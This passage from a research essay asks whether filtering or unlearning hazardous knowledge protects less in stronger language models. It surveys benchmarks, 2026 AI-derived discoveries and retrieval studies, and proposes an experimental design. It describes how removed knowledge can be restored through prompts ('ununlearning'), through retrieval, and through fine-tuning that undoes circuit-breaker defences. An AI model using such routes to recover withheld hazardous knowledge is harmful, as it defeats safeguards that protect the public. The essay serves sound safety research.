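| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 36% | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 28% | 49% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 52% | 66% | 54% |

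GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder science questions, even though they are meant for schoolchildren. The versions with extra physics training might do better. Talkie has eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but only matched it on the everyday scenes. Some of Talkie's apparent weakness comes from unfamiliar language, since it nearly caught up with Qwen3-4B when the scenes were in older English. But it was far behind Qwen3-4B in science, and Qwen3-4B is itself a small model, of the same family and size as two of the models that tried to reinvent removed algorithms.

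Modern models even do better than talkie on some questions about the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, recent reasoning models scored above 90% on knowledge and fill-in-the-blank questions. The conversational version of talkie struggled with the fill-in-the-blank ones.

Stronger models need more text, and the supply of old text is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT (2022). By comparison, the web archive that Mohri and colleagues discuss contains 240 trillion tokens. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model as capable as GPT-3 (2020) in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie as one of the largest historical models.

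Other languages would add text, but often not much. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gathered 6.7 billion tokens of Polish from before 1918, less than 3% of the amount talkie trained on. Scanning errors also make much of the existing text less useful for training. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Better transcription could help a lot, but it wouldn't produce a historical model as strong as the best current ones.

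### Answers that nobody had written down

Giving a strong model an unsolved problem is a similar test, because the model's training data includes the work that led up to the problem but not the answer.

One such problem was how quickly a computer can find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. An electricity company might use one to connect every house in a village with as little cable as possible. In 1995, Karger, Klein and Tarjan found a method whose average running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links, which is called linear time. But their method relies on random choices. The fastest proven method without random choices, which Chazelle published in 2000, was slower by a factor that grows without limit but stays below five for any network anyone could build. In 2002, Pettie and Ramachandran described a method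 that is as fast as any non-random method can be, but they couldn't prove how fast that was.

*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) gave a linear-time method that makes no random choices. It follows that Pettie and Ramachandran's method already ran in linear time. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers checked, simplified and clarified the result themselves. The model had an advantage over a scientist exploring a new field, because decades of research had already turned the problem into a precise question.

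A week later, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by unreleased Claude models. This type of encryption relies on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, such as finding the grid point closest to a given location. Cryptographers expect it to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The proofs have passed the proof checker Lean.

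The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, describes the attack as a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for certain lattice problems. Such an algorithm is much faster than an exponential one but can still be hopelessly slow. For a problem of size n = 1,000, typical examples of the three kinds of growth are:

| Growth | Example | Steps |
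|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n³ | 10^9 |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log₂ n) | about 10^30 |
| Exponential | 2^n | about 10^301 |

Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes an MIT cryptographer who says it would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". The attack matters here because the models derived something new about a well-studied subject, even though it has little practical use.

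Some smaller results show in more detail what information and tools a model may have. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave the model open problems from public collections, including 10 for which nine years of work had failed to find or prove the best solution. Rybin gave the model each problem and its type, and told it to design its own algorithms to prove the tightest limits it could on the best solution. A single copy of the model worked on each problem for about 30 minutes on average. It used existing open-source programs for parts of the work and could search the internet. A few of the best solutions were already in the literature, so a problem that a public collection lists as open isn't always a clean test of whether a model can derive the answer itself.

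### From open problems to removed knowledge

A removed result should usually be much easier to find than the answer to a famous open problem, because someone has already found it, sometimes quickly. Dijkstra said he worked out his algorithm in about 20 minutes. A model that can answer a question specialists had left open for decades could almost certainly rediscover Dijkstra's algorithm if that were all it had lost. The models Zhao and colleagues tested failed completely on moderately hard algorithms, but that is probably because they were weak. Removing a single theorem or algorithm from the strongest models probably gives very little protection.

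Removing a whole subject could still provide a lot of protection. The models behind the 2026 discoveries could build on earlier literature, whereas a model without any cryptography would first have to reinvent the field's basic tools, and might not come up with the question. Nobody had written down the lattice attack, so a filter could only have removed the cryptography that the models used to build it. There seems to be no published experiment that removes a whole subject from a frontier model and then tests the model on that subject's problems.

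Announcements of discoveries also seldom include the number of failed attempts. A model that solves one open problem in a thousand can produce the same headline as one that solves half of them. A low success rate matters much more when a person has to spend weeks checking each attempt than when a computer can check them.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why checking matters so much. A discovery is by definition absent from the training data, so it has to come from the probability that a model assigns to statements it has never seen. Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce as if they were facts, can come from that same probability. According to the paper, discoveries and hallucinations remain partly mixed even among the most plausible conjectures. Using a proof checker or running a program can separate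 them afterwards. The discoveries of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that models can derive missing results in mathematics and computing, but much weaker evidence about chemistry or biology, where someone may have to test each guess in a laboratory.

Existing measurements can settle some questions about the physical world without new laboratory work, as measurements of Mercury's orbit did for general relativity. If a filter removes a theory but leaves the measurements, a strong model can still test its guesses against them.

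## Supplied documents and tools: how their use changes with model strength

Stronger models tend to gain more from text they never trained on, but how much more depends on the task. Even a fairly weak model can look up an answer in a short passage. The gap between weak and strong models is larger when a model has to learn a subject from a manual or find the right documents itself.

### Looking up an answer

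O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a nonexpert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

This result supports an argument that Shumailov and colleagues made in July 2024, before these models existed. They pointed out that a prompt can reintroduce whatever a developer has removed from the weights, and called this "ununlearning". They concluded that even perfect unlearning isn't enough and that developers must also filter content while the model is in use.

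The open-book test was easy by design, so it can't show whether model strength matters. The model was given a short, preselected passage that contained the answer. If a 6.9-billion-parameter model can do this, a stronger one has little room to do better. Strength can make a difference only in harder tasks, such as finding sources, judging whether they are right, combining them and acting on them.

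One defence, circuit breaking, did interfere with looking things up. O'Brien and colleagues applied it after training to scramble a model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when given the abstract, but they lost this resistance when an attacker also fine-tuned them.

### The same passages at different model sizes

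Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. For each test question, a search program gave the model five passages from a collection outside the model's training data. Larger models gained more from these passages by some measures but not others.

The first measurement was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. When the document collection and the amount of training per parameter stayed the same, the improvement in loss was proportional to N^(−δ), where N is the number of parameters. On seven of nine tests δ was positive, between 0.34 and 1.30, so smaller models gained more. On a set of hard school science questions δ was 0.47, so a model ten times larger gained only about a third as much.

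Measured by accuracy, the gain was greater for larger models on all six multiple-choice tests. The exponent was now negative. On two of the science tests it was about −0.9 and −1.1, so the gain on those tests grew roughly in proportion to model size. The trend reversed because accuracy also depends on the wrong answers, as these invented figures show.

| | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the best wrong answer | Model's choice |
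|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no passages | 1% | 4% | Wrong |
| Small model with passages | 8% | 12% | Wrong |
| Large model, no passages | 30% | 35% | Wrong |
| Large model with passages | 45% | 25% | Right |

The passages make the correct answer eight times as probable in the small model and 1.5 times as probable in the large one, but only the large model changes its choice. Accuracy is closer to what a user cares about, so this result favours the claim that stronger models recover more of the missing knowledge.

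However, most of the benefit came from reminding the models of things they had already read. When Singh and colleagues drew the passages from the models' own training text, models with 728 million parameters or more still got 72–92% of the improvement in the correct answer's probability. A thoroughly filtered model would have read nothing about the removed subject, so passages could not help it in this way. New text added most in models that had trained on little text for their size, which may be the closer comparison for a subject that a filter has removed.

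Retrieval could also replace a good deal of training. Once a model had trained on more than about five tokens per parameter, adding a token to the searchable collection typically reduced the loss as much as training on several more tokens. A fairly small collection, with one token per parameter, typically gave 91% of the largest gain the researchers observed.

### Misleading passages

A supplied document may be wrong or irrelevant. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such text sways seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. They put a short text before a factual prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured how much it raised the model's score for a wrong answer that the text mentioned. This tendency to favour words just because they appeared in the prompt is called contextual entrainment. The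 increase followed a power law in model size, N^b, and the last column below is calculated from the exponents.

| Text before the prompt | Example | Exponent b | Effect of a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Germany's capital is Munich | −0.33 | 53% smaller boost |
| True and related | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | −0.135 | 27% smaller |
| True but irrelevant | The water is warm | +0.09 | 23% larger |
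| Random word | Calculator | +0.22 | 65% larger |

Larger models resisted false statements better but were more likely to copy irrelevant words. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The scores are logarithmic, so other things equal, a boost of 9.69 multiplies the wrong answer's odds by about 16,000, and a boost of 2.30 by about 10. The four exponents had the same signs in a second family, Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

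Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models resist a false statement because it conflicts with what they have stored. If so, a large filtered model could lose this advantage on the subject the filter removed, and might be misled by a bad document about as easily as a small model. The experiment doesn't test this, because none of the models used had any knowledge removed.

Training also affects how much a model relies on supplied text. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each accompanied by eight documents. When more of those documents were on the right subject, models across the size range later did better with helpful documents, but worse with misleading ones or none. A newer model might therefore get more out of a supplied document because its developer trained it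 on long, informative texts, even if it reasoned no better than its predecessor.

### Learning an unfamiliar subject

The best test of whether models can learn from supplied text uses material that none of them has seen. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 long texts, including the laws of an invented country, manuals for new products and data from experiments. Some texts were entirely fictional, some altered real facts, and others covered very recent or obscure material. Models had to complete 1,899 tasks, such as deciding a legal case or troubleshooting a product. Without the texts, the success rate was below 1%, so nearly all of a model's score comes from using them.

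The table shows six of the ten models tested. The last two columns give the share of failures in which a model ignored something in the text and the share in which it misused it. One failure can involve both.

| Model | All tasks solved | Following procedures | Finding patterns in data | Failures that ignored the text | Failures that misused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% | 55% | 62% |
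| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 22.6% | 15.1% | 56% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 21.4% | 11.7% | 59% | 65% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 60% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 16.4% | 10.1% | 56% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 14.2% | 8.0% | 66% | 60% |

Newer models did not always do better. In a separate study, *From Context to Skills* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 11.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.1, released about seven months later, solved 21.1%. But GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1. Dou and colleagues found that it had trouble following long texts and broke rules stated in them. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Stronger models ignored the text less often, but when they failed, they misused it about as often as weaker ones did.

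The low scores make the models look worse at learning than they are. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, which average 16.6 per task. If failures were independent across criteria, a model would need to meet 91.7% of them to score 23.7%, and 88.5% to score 13.2%. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, but a fairly small difference in how well two models use a text could still produce a large difference in their scores.

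Missing information explains few of the failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the supplied text. It also tested twelve methods of helping models use the text, but these added little to giving them all of it. *From Context to Skills* had more success with notes that a model prepared on each text in advance, which raised GPT-4.1's score from 11.1% to 16.5%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's score without notes. Extra computing can therefore make up for some lack of strength, but the amount needed is large. On a related test, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) found that the note-preparing method used 2.4 to 3.1 million tokens per task.

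All the models in the table date from 2025, and the strongest current ones are several releases newer, so the absolute scores are out of date. A removed science might also be easier for a filtered model to learn than some of this material, because it would fit the related knowledge the model kept, whereas the altered facts in CL-bench conflict with what models have stored.

The pattern is less regular when models learn from experience. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* measures how much a system improves over a sequence of related tasks. With the earlier tasks kept in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.241 on the benchmark's scale, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.195 and GPT-5.4 gained 0.189. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line of models, so the stronger of the two Claude models gained less.

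### Finding the documents

Searching for documents is much harder for models than reading them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tests models on difficult research questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. It has 830 questions, which need about six documents each on average, according to *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026). GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions when given the right documents, but 15% when it had to find them with a keyword search tool. Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters, answered 83% with the documents supplied, and it fell further behind GPT-4.1 when both had to search.

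This suggests that model strength matters more for finding documents than for reading them. But *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that much of what looks like skill at searching is stored knowledge. One model got 44.5% of the original BrowseComp questions right within four attempts without searching at all. More than half of the models' searches started from their own guesses rather than from anything they had found. When the researchers removed the useful documents from the collection, the models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they answered from memory without searching.

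Removing knowledge might therefore make a model worse at searching as well as at recall. Someone who has never heard of a wolf tone, the howl that some cellos make on one note, wouldn't know to search for the term. A model that had lost the subject would have to search using a description of the sound, which might not turn up the name. A good introductory article would include the name, so this obstacle is probably larger for obscure subjects than for well-documented ones.

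To test how well models search without that stored knowledge, the researchers wrote 335 questions that depended on obscure events from the previous 90 days. No model scored above 2% from memory. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. Comparing three pairs of successive versions shows how much of each newer version's improvement carried over to the new questions.

| Older and newer version | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
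|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, V4 Pro | 51.4%, 61.4% | 37.6%, 38.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | 60.6%, 62.4% | 30.5%, 31.7% |
| GLM 5.0, 5.1 | 59.0%, 68.0% | 28.5%, 33.9% |

DeepSeek's ten-point improvement almost disappeared, while GLM kept more than half of its nine-point improvement. With only 335 questions, a difference of a point or so could be chance. Stronger models still did better, with the four leading commercial models scoring between 40.0% and 43.2%, ahead of every open-weight model. But the advantage was smaller than the older test suggested, and a comparison based on familiar subjects would exaggerate how much better a stronger model can search for removed knowledge.

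### What a model adds for someone who has the source

O'Brien and colleagues noted that a person who can find a hazardous document with a search tool could also read it without the model. This objection fits their own open-book test, in which the abstract made the answer obvious, but it is weaker when the source is hard to use. For example, someone repairing a 1960s tape recorder can find the drive belt's part number in the service manual without help from a weak model. A strong model might take the owner's description of a wavering sound, connect two chapters of the manual, and suggest checking the belt before replacing the motor. It can also pick out the useful pages, explain the jargon, and revise its advice when the first repair doesn't work.

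The models' measured advantage over people in finding sources is modest. Human searchers solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, close to the weaker models and 12 points below the best. The searchers had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, so the models' main advantage may be speed. An untrained person would probably have done worse. CL-bench tasks are closer to explanation and troubleshooting, but the benchmark scores the model's answer, and a correct answer doesn't always help a user who can't carry it out.

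How much a model helps its user is different from how much protection comes from removing its knowledge. The success rates below are invented, and they assume the user already has the right documents.

| | With a weak model | With a strong model |
|---|---|---|
| User without the model | 10% | 10% |
| User with the treated model | 12% | 50% |
| User with the unfiltered twin | 15% | 55% |

The protection gap is small in both columns, at 3 and 5 points, because the documents contain most of the removed knowledge. But the treated weak model adds only 2 points to what the user could do alone, while the treated strong model adds 40. In a case like this, the objection holds only for the weak model.

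These figures apply only if good documents exist and the user can get them. A company that runs its own model can keep hazardous documents out of its search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, because a filtered model can still learn from its prompt, the company could also give trusted users a database of the removed knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. Nobody can enforce such limits on an open-weight model, because its users can supply any document they find.

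## How to measure whether stronger models refill gaps more easily

The filtering experiments compared models of many sizes without letting them reason. Models could reason in the algorithm experiment, but it tested only three. To find out whether stronger models refill gaps more easily, researchers would have to remove the same knowledge from models of many strengths and let all of them try to recover it.

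### Remove a result and ask for it again

Robert Yang's *Unlearning as Ablation* describes the core of such an experiment, meant to test whether language models can produce new scientific knowledge or only remix what they have read. The experimenter picks a theorem or an algorithm, makes the model unlearn it along with everything that would reveal it, and checks that the knowledge is gone. The experimenter then gives the model basic axioms and tools and asks it to work out the result again. A proof checker such as Lean checks a theorem, and hidden tests check a program, so nobody has to decide whether an answer is close enough.

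Yang ran no experiments but suggested two places to start, a mid-level theorem from number theory or combinatorics and the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a long text without going back over letters it has already read. Zhao and colleagues later included that algorithm among their 20, and none of their unlearned models recovered it without a hint.

### Why the forget closure is hard to draw

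Yang uses the term "forget closure" for all the material that must be removed. It includes the result itself, its proofs and code, every rewording, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any chain of other facts from which a model could reconstruct it. Removing only the name and code of the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm isn't enough, because the model might still know Aho-Corasick, a related algorithm that searches for many words at once. With only one word to find, Aho-Corasick works in nearly the same way, so the model would have very little left to invent.

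Taken literally, the definition makes the experiment impossible, because it requires removing even the axioms that a theorem follows from, which leaves the model nothing to reason from. The experimenter therefore has to choose how far back to remove results, and can make both easy and hard tests from the same theorem by varying that choice. Rederiving the theorem takes only a few steps if the model loses just the theorem and the last intermediate result before it, but may take hundreds if the model loses everything down to the axioms.

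Even for simple facts, there is usually no single right set of facts to remove. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. Suppose a model has to forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. It could still deduce this if it knows that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, so it must forget at least one of those facts too. Forgetting either one blocks this deduction, but the model may be able to make others through other relatives. For more than half the facts, the researchers found 6 to 17 different minimal sets to remove. Finding the set that an unlearned model has come closest to forgetting can be NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case.

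Wu and colleagues considered using real facts, but real databases were too incomplete. Some listed country A as a neighbour of country B without listing B as a neighbour of A. A science is much harder to map than a family because nobody has written down all the ways its results imply one another, so any closure drawn around a real subject will be partly guesswork.

The same study also tested four unlearning methods on four language models. The methods destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts when they removed a single fact deeply enough that the model couldn't deduce it. They worked better on the larger models, perhaps because larger models connect related facts more closely and so lose them together. This is slight evidence against the claim that removal protects less in stronger models, but the four models came from three companies and differed in much more than size.

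### The full design

Yang's test shows whether one model can rederive one result. Testing the claim means varying four things.

| What varies | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Strength of the model | Five sizes from one family, each with short and long reasoning |
| What the experimenter removes | Nothing, the target by filtering, the target by unlearning, or an unrelated topic |
| What the model may use | Nothing, a general hint, a step-by-step hint, documents, or search and programming tools |
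| Distance to the target | About 1, 5, 20 or 100 steps from what the model has kept |

Researchers should cross all four factors, so that they test every model under every combination. A strong model might close the gap on five-step targets without help but need documents to close it on hundred-step ones, and researchers who varied one factor at a time would miss this.

With five model sizes and two reasoning lengths, the table gives 800 combinations. Running each one 128 times takes about 100,000 attempts for one target at each distance. Computers can run and mark these automatically. The main expense is removing the targets, because filtering means training a model from scratch. Zhao and colleagues called this cost prohibitive, and it would be if each of 40 targets needed its own model.

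Splitting the targets into two halves would avoid most of the expense. At each size, researchers train one model without the targets in half A and another without those in half B. Each model serves as the unfiltered comparison for the targets removed from the other, so two training runs per size cover all 40. The targets within each half should come from different areas, because otherwise removing one would also remove knowledge needed to infer another.

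The settings with documents and search would show whether removing a model's knowledge of a subject also makes it worse at searching for information on that subject. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no direct test of this in large models.

Counting steps is easiest in mathematics, where a library of computer-checked proofs records which earlier results each proof uses. But the count depends on what is treated as one step, and a strong model may do in one step what takes a weak one five. A second measure of difficulty would help, such as how long people take to complete a task, which *BRIDGE* (2026) ties to the task's difficulty. To use this measure for rederivation, we would need to time people who are competent in the field but haven't seen the result.

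### The regression

A regression is a formula that researchers fit to data to see how an outcome depends on several things at once. Let A be a model's ability, and let R be 1 if the target was among the things removed and 0 otherwise. The simplest version is:

success = a + b × A + c × R + d × (A × R)

Here *b* is how much each unit of ability helps a model that kept the target, and *c* is the effect of removal on a model whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. The coefficient of the product term, *d*, is how much the effect of removal changes with each unit of ability. Removal lowers success, so a positive *d* means removal hurts stronger models less, as the claim predicts, and a negative *d* means it hurts them more. Further terms would show whether *d* differs between hints and documents, or between near and distant targets.

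"Success" can be measured as a percentage or as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% gives odds of 4. On the percentage scale, *d* shows whether the protection gap is narrower or wider in stronger models, in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, it shows whether removal divides the odds of success by a smaller or larger factor in stronger models. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which studies when models take actions that nobody authorised, prefers log-odds because a rise from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% is about the same change on that scale, since each roughly doubles the odds.

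### When the two scales disagree

The two scales can give *d* opposite signs. Suppose a weak and a strong pair of models each make 1,000 attempts per model, with these invented results:

| | Weak pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin succeeds | 10% | 60% |
| Treated model succeeds | 1% | 30% |
| Protection gap | 9 points | 30 points |
| Twin's odds | 0.111 | 1.5 |
| Treated model's odds | 0.0101 | 0.429 |
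| Removal divides the odds by | 11 | 3.5 |

If A is 0 for the weak pair and 1 for the strong one, the fitted formulas are:

success in % = 10 + 50 × A − 9 × R − 21 × (A × R)

log-odds of success = −2.20 + 2.60 × A − 2.40 × R + 1.15 × (A × R)

The −21 means removal protects more in the stronger pair, whereas the +1.15 means it protects less. Both formulas reproduce all four success rates, so running more attempts wouldn't show which is right.

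On the percentage scale, removal can't lower the weak twin's success rate by more than 10 points, because the rate can't fall below zero, and the gap between the twin and the treated model has to shrink as both get close to 100%. Log-odds have no such limits, but they can exaggerate tiny differences. If a very strong twin succeeded 99.9% of the time and the treated model 99%, removal would divide the odds of success by about 10, nearly as much as in the weak pair, although both models would almost always succeed.

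Psychologists have met this problem before. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that a memory experiment measures how often people recall something, while the theory concerns how much they have stored, and nobody knows the exact relation between the two. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100 km drive, on which going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes for a driver who was going 40 km/h but only about 14 minutes for one who was going 60.

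Loftus showed that a change of scale can't remove an interaction if the lines on the graph touch or cross. Two results would therefore hold on any scale. If the weak treated model scores below its twin but the strong treated model matches its twin, the gap has closed, as long as both strong models score well below 100%. If the twins improve with strength but the treated models don't, removal protects more in stronger models. In the example above, the treated models improve but stay behind their twins, so the answer depends on the scale.

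The algorithm experiment is one of these uncertain cases. The protection gap was much wider for the Qwen model that reasons at length than for the one that doesn't, but unlearning divided the odds of success by about 10 in one and 9 in the other, so its effect was nearly the same on the log-odds scale. This is a rough calculation from average success rates. It can't be done for many individual algorithms, because a success rate of zero has no finite log-odds.

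Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, argue that the choice of scale should depend on the decision being made. In their invented example, a mentoring programme cuts resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. On the log-odds scale, mentoring appears to work better for remote staff. But a company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should mentor on-site staff, because mentoring prevents about four times as many resignations per hundred employees there. They recommend reporting results on every scale that makes sense.

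The percentage scale suits a user who gets one attempt and has to act on the answer. Someone who can make thousands of attempts and easily check them cares more about the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which is small in percentage points but large in log-odds. A developer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs its actual success rate after removal, whatever the sign of *d*.

Researchers can also avoid choosing a scale for success by measuring removal as a delay. In the example, the strong treated model succeeds 30% of the time, which puts it between the weak twin and the strong one. With more model sizes, researchers could find which unfiltered model it matches, as they do when they calculate the compute slowdown for predicting text. The match is the same whether they plot percentages or log-odds. The size of the delay does depend on the units for strength, so training compute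 or release date would be easier to interpret than an abstract ability score.

### Controls

Unlearning can damage abilities unrelated to the target knowledge. To measure this damage, the researchers run a placebo removal, applying the same method at the same strength to an unrelated topic of similar size. They then compare the treated model with both the placebo model and the untouched twin. If removing facts about medieval pottery hurts a model's ability to sort lists almost as much as removing sorting algorithms does, most of the apparent protection comes from general damage to the model.

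An audit should look for residual knowledge before the main test. Yang proposes reworded and multi-step questions, probes of the model's internal signals, and a little further training to see whether the knowledge returns. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* gives an example of a multi-step question. If a model knows that Tom swims and plays cricket and that Jack runs and plays cricket, asking what they have in common reveals that both play cricket. Researchers could also add a few invented details that no one could derive, such as a made-up name for each algorithm's inventor, to the text on each target before filtering it. A treated model that produces the name must have learned it from text the filter missed.

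The auditors should report how much residue they find at each model size and keep the leaky models in the analysis. Researchers can then check whether a positive *d* comes from better reasoning or from leaks that better filters would fix.

A model may also know the result but fail because it can't use it. To check, researchers tell the treated model the result and see whether it can write the program or finish the proof. The twin should take the same test, because instructions can make a task harder. Before unlearning, the Qwen Thinking model solved the Bellman-Ford problem in 87% of trials without hints and 59% with step-by-step hints. Zhao and colleagues think models given detailed hints make more mistakes because they follow the description instead of recalling a program they know.

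Strong models often write more before they answer, so the experiment needs a fixed budget of tokens and attempts to separate better reasoning from longer reasoning. Testing several budgets is better still, since the best use of a budget isn't obvious. Over 128 trials, the Thinking model in the algorithm experiment found no new algorithms after the first round, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that more fresh starts would help more than longer revision.

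Repeated attempts can also make a result look more certain than it is. Zhao and colleagues unlearned each algorithm once per model, so all 128 trials shared any quirks of that one training run. To measure how much removal itself varies, researchers would have to repeat the unlearning several times with different random settings.

### Measuring ability without testing the removed subject

If the ability test includes questions on the removed subject, treated models will look weaker than they are, and the regression will attribute some of the effect of removal to low ability. A score taken after unlearning would hide any damage to reasoning in the same way. It is safest to measure ability before removal and give the treated and untreated models in each pair the same score.

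Most current ability scores come from item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the version that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses, each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model with ability θ answers correctly with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Related methods can put models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks this way, and *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives each of 782 models a single score. Some of these scores are very uncertain. The typical standard error is 0.135, but the largest is 3.337.

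The claim is about reasoning, but a single score mixes reasoning with knowledge. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) avoids this by using separate questions on facts and on multi-step reasoning in eight scientific settings, and estimating a score for each type. A removal experiment could use only the reasoning score, after dropping every question that touches the removed subject.

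### Four ways to get a model without the knowledge

| Approach | Cost | How clean the removal is | Strength it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training filtered models from scratch | High, and rises steeply with size | Good, apart from what the filter misses | A few billion parameters so far |
| Unlearning in open-weight models | Low to moderate | Poor | The strongest open-weight models |
| Training only on old text | High | Good if the dates are right, but removes far more than the target | Low, because old text is scarce |
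| Inventing a world with new rules | Low | Nearly perfect if the rules are really new | Any model, including the strongest |

Filtering the training data is closest to what developers would do in practice. It also doesn't train a model to avoid deriving the answer, which unlearning may do. Unlearning can be used on much stronger models, but the amount of knowledge it fails to remove could also change with model strength. If it leaves more knowledge in larger models, they will seem better at rederiving the answer when they are only better at remembering it.

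Historical models such as talkie-1930 are better for studying discovery than for measuring whether stronger models refill gaps more easily, because researchers can't attribute a difference between such a model and its modern twin to any one missing result.

Researchers can avoid having to remove knowledge by testing models in an invented world. They make up some rules, work out the consequences by computer, and tell one copy of the model a useful consequence that the other copy has to derive. For example, they might define a new operation, a ⋆ b = a + b + a × b, and ask for the value of 1 ⋆ 1 ⋆ … ⋆ 1 with fifty ones. One copy is also told that the answer for *n* ones is 2^n − 1, while the other has to derive this formula or do all 49 calculations.

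This example also shows how a model may have seen an invented world's rules before. Adding 1 to both sides turns the right side into (a + 1) × (b + 1), so the new operation is ordinary multiplication shifted by 1, and a model that has seen the trick only has to recognise it. Researchers would need to generate rules at random and replace them often, since published ones end up in later training data. Even then, an invented world lacks the related knowledge that surrounds a real subject. A fact in the prompt also differs from one that a model learned from thousands of documents, so the gap between the two copies may differ from the gap that filtering would create.

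### The combination that would settle most

The main experiment should use pairs of models at several sizes, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, with enough further training to make both reason. Researchers could then use unlearning to remove the same knowledge from the unfiltered model in each pair that filtering kept out of the other. The difference between the two models at each size would show how inaccurate unlearning is as a measure of protection. If that error stayed steady as the models grew, researchers could reasonably correct for it in much stronger open-weight models that nobody can afford to retrain.

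Tests set in invented worlds would extend the range to the strongest commercial models. The small filtered models should be run on the same tests. If *d* has the same sign and a similar size for invented rules as for filtered theorems in the small models, the invented-world results become more credible evidence of what filtering would do in the large ones.

The biggest piece of evidence still missing would be a test of a filtered model near the frontier, which only a large developer could train. The test might not need a second, unfiltered model for comparison. A developer that already filters its data could list 40 harmless results in mathematics and programming, pick 20 at random, and add them to the filter. The other 20 would serve as the comparison, because the choice of which to remove was random. Repeating this with each new generation would show how the difference between the two sets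 changes in models that people actually use. With so few results, a single generation could reveal only a large effect, and targets that a computer can check would still leave out knowledge that someone has to test in a laboratory.

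## Forecasts: whether removal's value lies mostly in weaker models

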